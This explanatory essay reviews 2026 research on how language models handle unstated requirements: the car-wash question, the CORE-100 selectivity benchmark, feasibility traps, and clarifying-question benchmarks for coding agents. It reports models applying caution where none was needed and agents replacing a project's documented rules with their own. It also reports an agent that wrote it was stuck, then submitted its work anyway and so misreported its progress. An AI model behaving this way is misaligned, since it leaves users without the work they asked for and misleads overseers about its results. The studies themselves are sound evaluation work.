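A learned default can change when the developer updates the model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, and drops this large were almost twice as common as for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim. A company that relied on this default would have seen its product get worse even if it hadn't changed the prompt. Someone who asks a single question faces less risk, because they can read the answer and ask again.

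Stating every requirement is not a full remedy, because models miss a larger share of requirements when a prompt contains many. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time on average. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also missed many that had no obvious conflict.

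The drop looks worse under the all-or-nothing rule that Liu and colleagues apply to coding tasks. If failures were independent, a model that met each of 19 requirements 98.7 percent of the time would meet all of them in about 78 percent of its outputs. At 85.0 percent each, it would meet all of them in fewer than 5 percent. Real failures probably cluster, which would make both figures too low, but models clearly meet requirements less reliably when the list is long.

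Yang and colleagues also built a program that searches for the best set of requirements to include in a prompt. With Llama 3.3, it raised average accuracy by 3.8 percent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent, partly by dropping requirements that the model met by default. This supports the view that a short instruction can work better than a long one. But to find the right short instruction, somebody first had to list all the requirements and test the model on each, which is the work that learned defaults were supposed to save.

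### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. The question spread widely. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

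In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose to drive, the correct answer. On ten further tries, only five did so every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right. Opper also had a polling company ask 10,000 people, of whom 71.5 percent chose to drive. Some of the others may have tapped a button without thinking.

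Some right answers came from bad reasoning. On the single try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On the ten further tries, it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

Ten tries are also too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of getting ten right in a row. Opper's later polls, which show one answer per model, suggest that the answers can be unstable. In *I want to wash my car*, from May 2026, all six models chose to drive, including GPT-5.4. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, a June poll of 35 models, 22 chose to walk and 12 to drive. Those that chose to walk included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, which had a perfect score in February.

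By June the question had also become famous. Sonar Pro answered that one should drive and described the question as a known test of AI reasoning. A model exposed to text about the question can answer it correctly without having learned anything about cars.

### Knowing the fact and using it

Jo tested which prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer correctly when the car wash was 100 metres away, running 20 trials of each. With no extra instructions, the model never said to drive. It said to drive in 30 percent of trials when Jo supplied facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, and in 85 percent when Jo instead told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order.

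The task step seems to have mattered most. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and in terms of the person in the three failures. When the model answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. Jo acknowledges that this was a leading question, but the corrections show that the model had learned what a car wash requires and had not applied it.

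The remedy was much less reliable inside a long prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. They produced the right answer in all 100 trials when they were the main instruction in a ten-line prompt. When they were part of a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, they worked in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. One response began by advising the user to walk, then went through the four steps and correctly observed that the car had to be there.

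Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have led the model to give its answer before it had reasoned. That is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo didn't remove the instructions one at a time. Both studies are also small and use a single question and models from one company.

### Why a right answer is ambiguous

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out a problem with all of these tests. A model may answer "drive" because it has registered that the car must be at the car wash, or because it favours driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. To tell which, we can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car is no longer needed, so a model that had registered the requirement should answer "walk".

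Li and colleagues call the unstated requirement a *hidden constraint*. They write each scenario in an *Active* version, where the constraint applies, and a *Removed* version, where it doesn't. Let *p_A* be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, in the Active version, and *p_R* the probability that it does so in the Removed version. *Selectivity* is the difference:

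*S* = *p_A* − *p_R*

| How the model answers | *p_A* (wash the car) | *p_R* (buy a gift card) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives only if the car is needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always drives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always walks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models in the table both get a perfect score on a test that includes only the question about washing the car. Accuracy over both versions is (1 + *S*)/2, so a model that always answers "drive" gets only 0.5.

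A model can make two kinds of error. It misses a constraint that applies with probability 1 − *p_A*, and applies one that is absent with probability *p_R*. The ordinary score *p_A* exceeds the accuracy over both versions by

½[*p_R* − (1 − *p_A*)]

The usual kind of test therefore flatters any model that is more often too cautious than not cautious enough.

### Results on CORE-100

To measure selectivity, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios. Each scenario has two versions that differ by one small edit, called a *minimal pair*. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw both versions of the same scenario. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better option for each version and the scenario passed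 other checks on clarity. They then had ten models choose between two options, seven times for each version.

| | *p_A* | *p_R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
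| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Every model applied constraints that weren't there more often than it missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the Active versions but ranked fourth on selectivity, because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the cautious option even when the reason for it had been removed. A trash robot with the same fault might refuse to throw away a broken toaster because people usually want to keep their electronics.

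The human figure is probably too high, since the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is also well within the margin of error, as the model's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92.

Selectivity also gives the two errors equal weight, although one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go home and fetch the car. An adviser unsure whether the car was needed would be right to lean towards driving. A low score therefore shows that a model's answers don't follow the constraint closely, but not that its advice does much harm.

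When the models missed a constraint, it was usually that some object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash. In these scenarios, they chose the cautious option in 73 percent of the cases that called for it, compared with 92 percent or more for other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they said drive only 46 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in this group of scenarios, while GPT-5.4 answered 47 percent correctly.

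### How distance outweighs the car

Li and colleagues also looked at how seven models with publicly available weights arrive at their answers. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive". For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

All seven models favoured driving more as the distance grew, in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop. When the errand was washing the car, the preference for driving was simply stronger at every distance. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favour driving as strongly at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres.

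At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B favours walking to the coffee shop by odds of about 4,400 to 1. For the car wash, the odds drop sharply to about 130 to 1, but the model still favours walking until the distance reaches 2 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B favours walking to the coffee shop by only about 2.5 to 1. For the car wash, a shift of similar size makes it favour driving by about 8 to 1, and it favours driving at every longer distance too. It gets the car wash right mainly because it has little preference for walking to begin with.

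However, the researchers measured these probabilities before the models had written any reasoning, so the curves may not hold for a model that works through the problem first.

### Prompts that only look like remedies

A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will raise its score on any test where caution is always right. To check for this, Li and colleagues tested four models with three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations, DeepSeek R1 with the goal broken into steps, gave a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.041.

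In an earlier set of 500 prompts that were not minimal pairs, listing the necessary conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. But it made GPT-5.4 slightly less selective on CORE-100. The two sets differ in several ways, so it isn't clear why the results disagree. It is also unclear whether Jo's four steps would do better, because Jo never asked a version of the question in which walking was right.

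Stating the constraint did help the weaker models. When the researchers added a clause saying, for example, that the couch is too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the Active versions rose from 80 to 97 percent. But users can add such a clause only if they realize that the model needs it.

The same bias can affect grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers. When they told it which constraint the scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the Removed versions as wrong. Given only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes.

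### Requests that cannot be carried out

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested a harder skill. Its 1,145 items ask for a plan or a calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include many numbers, which can lead the model to start calculating. The right response is to point out the impossibility instead of supplying the plan.

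Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8 percent of items, and GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5 percent. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30 percent. Results got worse as the number of irrelevant figures increased. Wu and colleagues call this *salience bias*, in which details that stand out in a request distract the model from what the task requires.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4 percent of these traps. On CORE-100 a model only has to choose the right one of two options, but here it has to object to the request without being prompted. The researchers also rewrote items until a strong model failed them and kept only those, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

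Sometimes a model mentioned the problem and then supplied the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the impossibility again without the surrounding task. Because more than 90 percent of the new answers were right, the researchers conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but the task suppresses it. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covered only cases where the model had already noticed the problem. They didn't retest the items where a model had calculated an answer without objecting, which made up 29 to 60 percent of answers, depending on the model.

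They also found that telling models to check feasibility first helped a great deal. But their set contains no feasible requests, so a model that looked for a flaw in every request would lose no marks for doing so. The results on CORE-100 are a reason to check whether the same instruction makes models object to sensible requests.

### What this says about common sense

McCarthy defined a program with common sense as one that draws for itself the immediate consequences of what it knows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain that a car must be at the car wash, but usually only after someone had asked how the car would get there, so it had the relevant knowledge but did not show common sense on that question. A few wrong answers to a viral puzzle can't show that a model lacks common sense altogether, since some people fail the question too and nobody concludes that about them. Stronger evidence comes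 from a set of 100 ordinary scenarios, in which most models followed the constraints less closely than people did.

The studies support part of this view. The models have learned a vast number of defaults, and the best of them handle most hidden constraints about as well as the raters. A short instruction works well when the user wants what most people want and will check the result before relying on it. It works less well when an unusual condition should override a familiar habit, such as walking short distances. The user may not notice the failure, because models that advised walking usually argued for it confidently, citing fuel and exercise.

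Newer models may have closed much of the remaining gap, but no results on the car wash question, CORE-100 or the salience test seem to have appeared for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but skill at mathematics may not carry over to such questions. A newer version doesn't always do better on them either. In Opper's June poll, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer, "drive", while its successor, Opus 4.7, answered "walk".

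## The view that the machine should ask

A trash robot that is unsure about an old envelope could hold it up and ask. A *clarifying question* is one the agent puts to the person who set the task to settle an open point. Asking avoids much of the work that the other views require. Nobody has to list every requirement in advance, and the agent can find out what this owner wants instead of relying on what owners usually want. But questions take time to answer, and an owner who had to answer one about each of 90 doubtful objects might save no time by using the robot.

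### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best reading of the task is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of a question. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss (the average over many such cases) is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, it loses only *c*. So it should ask when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *c*

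Suppose a misreading causes a loss of *C* = 10 and asking a question causes a loss of *c* = 1. An agent that is 70 percent sure of its reading has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 if it acts, so it should ask. At 95 percent the expected loss from acting is 0.5, so it should act. The break-even point is 1 − *c*/*C*, or 90 percent. If the mistake would delete the only copy of a family's photographs, a loss of 1,000, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9 percent sure.

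This assumes that the agent must either ask or act on its best guess, but there may also be a safe option. Suppose a robot finds an object that is 80 percent likely to be trash. Throwing out something the owner wants is a loss of 10, and leaving a piece of trash behind is a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is then 2 for taking the object and 0.4 for leaving it. The robot should leave it without asking, because even a perfect answer would reduce the expected loss by only 0.4.

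The rule also depends on the user being able to answer. If only 30 percent of questions get a useful reply, asking at 70 percent confidence saves 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average, which is less than it loses.

An agent that considers one question at a time can ask too few when a task has several gaps. Suppose a task has five independent gaps, the agent would guess each one correctly with probability 0.85, a result with any wrong guesses has a loss of 10, and each question adds a loss of 1. Without questions, all five guesses are right with probability 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, so the expected loss is about 5.6. Asking about one gap raises that probability to 0.52 and saves about 0.8, less than the 1 lost by asking, so the agent asks nothing. It should ask all five questions, which would reduce the expected loss to 5.

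### When the agent is wrongly sure

An agent has to use its own estimate of *p*. Suppose it is always 99 percent sure of its reading but is right only 60 percent of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 0.1 and acts, but its real expected loss is 4. With these values it will never ask, however often it is wrong. The rule works only if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that when it is 70 percent sure of a reading, it is right about 70 percent of the time, and so on for other levels of confidence.

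One way to get an estimate is to have the model rate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells an agent to rate how much a request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and to ask a question when the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference on at least one open choice. The prompt also tells the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, which helps it ignore choices the user doesn't care about. But the scale doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. With a single threshold, an agent would need to be just as unsure before asking which files to delete as before asking which font to use.

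### How much the answers help

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. They tested whether agents noticed that information was missing, asked useful questions and used the answers. Interaction improved performance by up to 74 percent compared with working alone. Questions could help more on unfamiliar work, because models have memorised many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and may not need the missing details.

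*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some files, and may ask any number of questions. A second agent plays the client and answers from the complete requirements, while a third checks each reply before the coding agent sees it. When the coding agent decides it has asked enough, it builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every test.

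OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67 percent of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 percent. Astra's lead is within the margin of error, and it may have had an advantage because it helped write the tasks and tests. GLM-5.3 Flash had the lowest score, passing 39 percent.

For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured what happened without questions and with the complete requirements from the start:

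| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions took Luna and Flash from almost certain failure to passing a large share of the tasks. It closed 62 percent of the gap to the pass rate with complete requirements for Luna, and about half of it for Flash. Even with complete requirements, Luna failed 25 percent of the tasks and Flash failed 29 percent.

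The researchers also tested whether agents had understood what the client wanted. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, each agent answered questions about the requirements, 512 in all. Across the nine models, the correlation between scores on these questions and the share of tasks passed was 0.89. That may only mean that more capable models do better at both. The comparison in the table is stronger evidence that information from the client matters, because only that information changes between runs of the same model on the same tasks.

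The simulated client is probably more helpful than a real one, whose mistakes are rarely corrected before a freelancer hears them. The checker sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 replies for revision, and 46 percent of those changed from wrong to right.

### From answers to working software

The agents in SWE-Clar were told to clarify critical details, but they still stopped asking early. Excluding conversations of unusual length, they obtained full information on only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the others from the files or from partial answers. They also misunderstood some of what they heard, and gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

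*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models vague descriptions of 480 open-source projects and let them ask up to 16 questions about each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2 percent of the test cases. No model passed every test on more than 13 projects. GPT-5.5 obtained slightly more of the hidden requirements than Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower.

For 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave the agents the vague description along with every answer they could have obtained by asking. Four of the six models still did worse than with the same information in a complete, organised specification. An agent that receives its requirements as a string of separate replies therefore has to remember and combine them, much as Balzer's prototype completed partial descriptions from the surrounding text.

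This may also explain why Luna and Flash did much worse when they could go on asking questions while they wrote the code than when they had to finish asking first. Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and Flash's from 39 to 13. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept changing what the agents had assumed, and that the agents confused old assumptions with current requirements. The agents also gave less accurate answers about what the client wanted, which fits this explanation. A better record of the requirements might remove the disadvantage, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

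### Whether agents know when to ask

SWE-Clar tells its agents to ask, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the need on their own. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half of them changes to existing software and half database queries. People edited each task to contain three to five *blockers*, which are gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve alone. In one database task, for example, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, but "quick" isn't defined.

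The agent has a tool for asking a human, which a language model operates. If a question concerns one of the blockers, the tool returns the missing information, and otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. The researchers kept a task only if the models they used for checking almost never passed it without the tool. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts:

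| Model | Database, all information given | Database, may ask | Software, all information given | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

(The text of the paper puts the best scores with questions at 38 and 12 percent, slightly different from its own table.)

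The models could do most of these tasks but didn't ask for what they needed. Trinh and colleagues score the questions by precision (here, the share that concern a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers that the agent resolves). If an agent resolves 80 percent of the blockers but only 8 percent of its 50 questions are relevant, the harmonic mean of the two is 14.5 percent. On the software tasks, no model resolved more than about 36 percent of the blockers.

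The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked broad or badly aimed questions on the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice a problem, but in 45 percent of the failures the researchers classed under alignment, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. An agent that does this may estimate *p* well and still not act on the estimate.

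These conditions are deliberately harsh. Missing one blocker makes a task almost impossible, so an agent that resolves four out of five will usually fail. The researchers also rejected gaps that a lucky guess could fill. The scores therefore don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The test also didn't include Astra or the other newest models.

The results also seem to conflict with the finding that agents should ask before they start coding, but both fit a routine in which the agent explores first, then asks, and then builds. Many gaps become apparent only when an agent inspects the materials it has. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the blockers in a database task when it could inspect the database, compared with 11 percent when it had only the task's text. The agents in SWE-Clar could also inspect the client's files before coding. However, this routine would miss any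 gap that appears only once the program runs.

Other researchers have tried to help agents choose better questions. *Ask or Assume?*, a 2026 study by Edwards and Schuster, tested whether agents can recognise that a description lacks crucial context, using another underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. According to *CONTRA* (2026), their method often misses necessary questions because it lets the model decide whether to ask. CONTRA instead looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. This fits the decision rule, since an answer can't reduce the agent's loss unless it changes what the agent does. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA had the best balance of precision and recall among the four methods it compared, for all four coding agents.

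### Why agreement is not understanding

Many methods detect gaps by having a model answer the same request several times. If the answers differ, the request is probably unclear, and the agent asks about the difference. If they agree, the agent goes ahead. But *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that a model often gives the same wrong answer every time.

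In one example, the request is for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote a program that returned the largest number, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. For the list [3, 4.5, "a"], the model's program would return 4.5 instead of the intended 3. Because the model never produced the intended reading, comparing its answers with one another would not have revealed the mismatch.

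To find such cases, the researchers sort programs into clusters by what they do. Let *T* be a set of test inputs. Two programs *P* and *P′* belong to the same cluster if

*P*(*x*) = *P′*(*x*) for every *x* in *T*

They sample programs one at a time and stop as soon as a program falls into a second cluster. If ten programs in a row fall into one cluster, they count the model as having settled on a single reading, which they call *semantic collapse*. The collapse is *benign* if the programs are right and *detrimental* if they are wrong. The agent can't tell which has happened, because the ten programs agree in both cases.

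With GPT-4.1-mini, they found detrimental collapse in about 3 percent of the tasks in HumanEval, 11 percent in MBPP and 32 percent in LiveCodeBench, three standard sets of programming problems that researchers generally assume to be well specified. Across the study's three models, the rate was 10 to 16 percent on MBPP and 18 to 32 percent on LiveCodeBench. The rate was 23 to 55 percent on versions of MBPP that other people had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

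Not all of these failures are misreadings. LiveCodeBench contains difficult competition problems, and a model may understand one and still make the same programming error ten times. Removing information from its problems barely changed the rate, so the 32 percent figure probably reflects difficulty more than unclear wording. The rise on MBPP is better evidence of misreading, because only the descriptions changed and the tests still required the same programs. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

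Bayes' rule explains why agreement among a model's programs can be worthless as evidence of what the user meant. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the largest number or the largest whole number, and the model writes a program for the largest number 99 percent of the time. The user would have typed the same words in either case, so the model's answers don't depend on which one the user meant. The chance that ten programs all look for the largest number is about 90 percent under either reading, so seeing them agree leaves the odds even. The agreement shows only that the model usually picks that reading.

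On average, the unclear requests made the programs less consistent, so disagreement between programs is a good reason to ask. But all ten programs agreed on between half and three quarters of the unclear MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

More samples help only up to a point. If *k* samples agree, one can be confident at level 1 − *δ* that the model has a chance of at most *ε* of producing anything different next time, where

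*k* = log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*), rounded up

At 95 percent confidence, ten matching samples reduce *ε* only to about 26 percent, and getting it below 1 percent takes about 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples per problem would cost over $391 for the 378 short problems in MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten. More sampling won't help if the model never produces the intended reading.

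The researchers also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked questions whenever its programs disagreed. A language model that knew the intended program played the user. The figures are percentages of tasks:

| Unclear version | Solved without questions | Solved with questions | Solved from the original description | Settled on a wrong program without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 23.0 |
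| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 32.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |

Questions helped, especially with ambiguous and incomplete requests, but the agent asked none on many of the tasks it got wrong. Its questions could cover only differences among its own programs. If every program returned the largest number in a list and they differed only in how they handled an empty list, the agent would ask about empty lists but not about whether to consider only whole numbers.

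ClarifyCoder trains a model to ask questions, using training examples produced by a method of this kind, so the model may inherit the same weakness. An agent could instead show the user what its program does, as TiCoder does with proposed tests. A user who sees that [3, 4.5, "a"] gives 4.5 can object, even if the agent had not detected a gap. But this works only if the example exposes the gap, which a list of whole numbers would not do.

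### Fewer and better questions

An agent that asks about everything would avoid this problem, but people would soon stop answering. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask fewer and more useful questions about software problems. They rewarded it for specific questions that the problem description didn't already answer, that the user could probably answer, and that sought the kind of information most closely linked to success. They then compared it with other models on 250 underspecified problems, using the same separate agent to do the coding each time.

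| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None needed (full description) | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked the user fewer questions. With 3.0 questions per problem, it solved an extra 14.4 percent of the problems compared with asking nothing. By the decision rule, its questions are worth asking if solving a problem is worth more than the trouble of answering about 21 questions (3.0/0.144). For GPT-5, the figure is about 39.

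Vijayvargiya and colleagues found across different sets of questions that, as the number of questions rose, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. Users can usually paste in an error message, but few could describe the internal state of a program. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4 percent of the problems, hardly more than when it asked no questions. In one case where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

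Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model on their own tasks. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant. A further reward for the share of blockers found also encouraged asking. Training improved the precision and recall of the model's questions and the share of tasks it passed. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about software, and one trained only on software tasks got better at asking about databases, so the models seem to have learned something general about noticing gaps. But each kind had only 30 test tasks.

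Both rewards penalize the agent for bothering the user, but neither measures how much a real user is bothered. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures this burden by the number of turns an agent takes to obtain missing information, and reports averages from 1.49 to 2.40 for eleven agents. By that measure, an agent that asked ten questions in a single message would place very little burden on the user. The simulated users in most of these studies also reply immediately and never lose patience.

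In a small study, *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025), human raters preferred the answers of a coding assistant that could ask questions to those of an ordinary one in about 80 percent of cases. The raters judged how focused, appropriate and faithful the answers were, but not whether the questions were worth the effort.

Records from products in daily use would help to fill this gap. Trinh and colleagues write that agents such as Claude Code, which has a tool for asking the user questions, rarely use such tools at the right time. They base this claim on remarks by well-known AI researchers and on test results, not on usage records. A developer setting *c* would need to know how often agents interrupt people, how long people take to reply, and how often people ignore the question or give up on the task.

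## How far an agent may go beyond the words

A clarifying question doesn't help much when the person answering it is mistaken. The shop owner who wanted a module to retry payments didn't know that most timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent could learn this only from the request logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires and look for the rest of the evidence itself. Critics can accept this but hold that the instruction also limits what the agent may do. In their view, an agent asked for a retry module lacks permission to do anything else, even if it works out what else would be good for the shop.

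### Requirements the user doesn't know about

To test whether agents can find such requirements, Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements, and the agent succeeds only if its work meets all five. The opening instruction covers none of the requirements in 39 percent of the tasks, one requirement in 50 percent and two in the rest. Human reviewers checked that an agent could discover every missing requirement from the project's code, its records or an experiment.

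A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the project's owner. If a delivery fails, the simulated owner learns of one consequence that a real owner might notice, such as a customer charged twice, and asks for another attempt. The agent can deliver up to four times.

The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the agent receives the complete requirements. In another, it gets the partial instruction and a prompt to treat the owner's messages as evidence. In the literal condition, it gets the partial instruction but must do only what the owner explicitly asked. The table gives the percentage of tasks that eight leading models completed:

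| Model | Complete requirements | Partial, as evidence | Partial, as evidence, after four deliveries | Partial, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 18.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 1.6 |
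| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

The share of tasks the models completed on their first delivery was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the complete requirements. They did especially badly on the research tasks. An agent often discovers a missing software requirement when it runs the program, but a missing research requirement, such as a budget limit, may appear only in records that the agent has to read.

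Treating the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements that models met on the first delivery by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points over the literal condition. The share of tasks they completed rose by only 1.5 to 18.8 points, so much of the improved work was still unacceptable. The literal condition is also an extreme comparison, because its prompt forbids agents from inferring further requirements from the project's records, and most people don't run their agents that way.

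After the first delivery, agents depended heavily on the owner's complaints. By the next delivery they had fixed 37.0 to 58.7 percent of the problems the owner reported, but they met at most 17.6 percent of the remaining requirements before anyone mentioned them. Agents often fixed the reported case and left the underlying rule unmet, as if they had changed the payment module to skip only the order in the complaint. Making agents investigate and write a plan before changing anything didn't raise first-delivery success for any of the three models the researchers tried it on.

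### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts, including some by four smaller models, and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own | 25 |
| The agent's own test showed the fault, but it didn't fix it | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
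| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise broke down | 24 |

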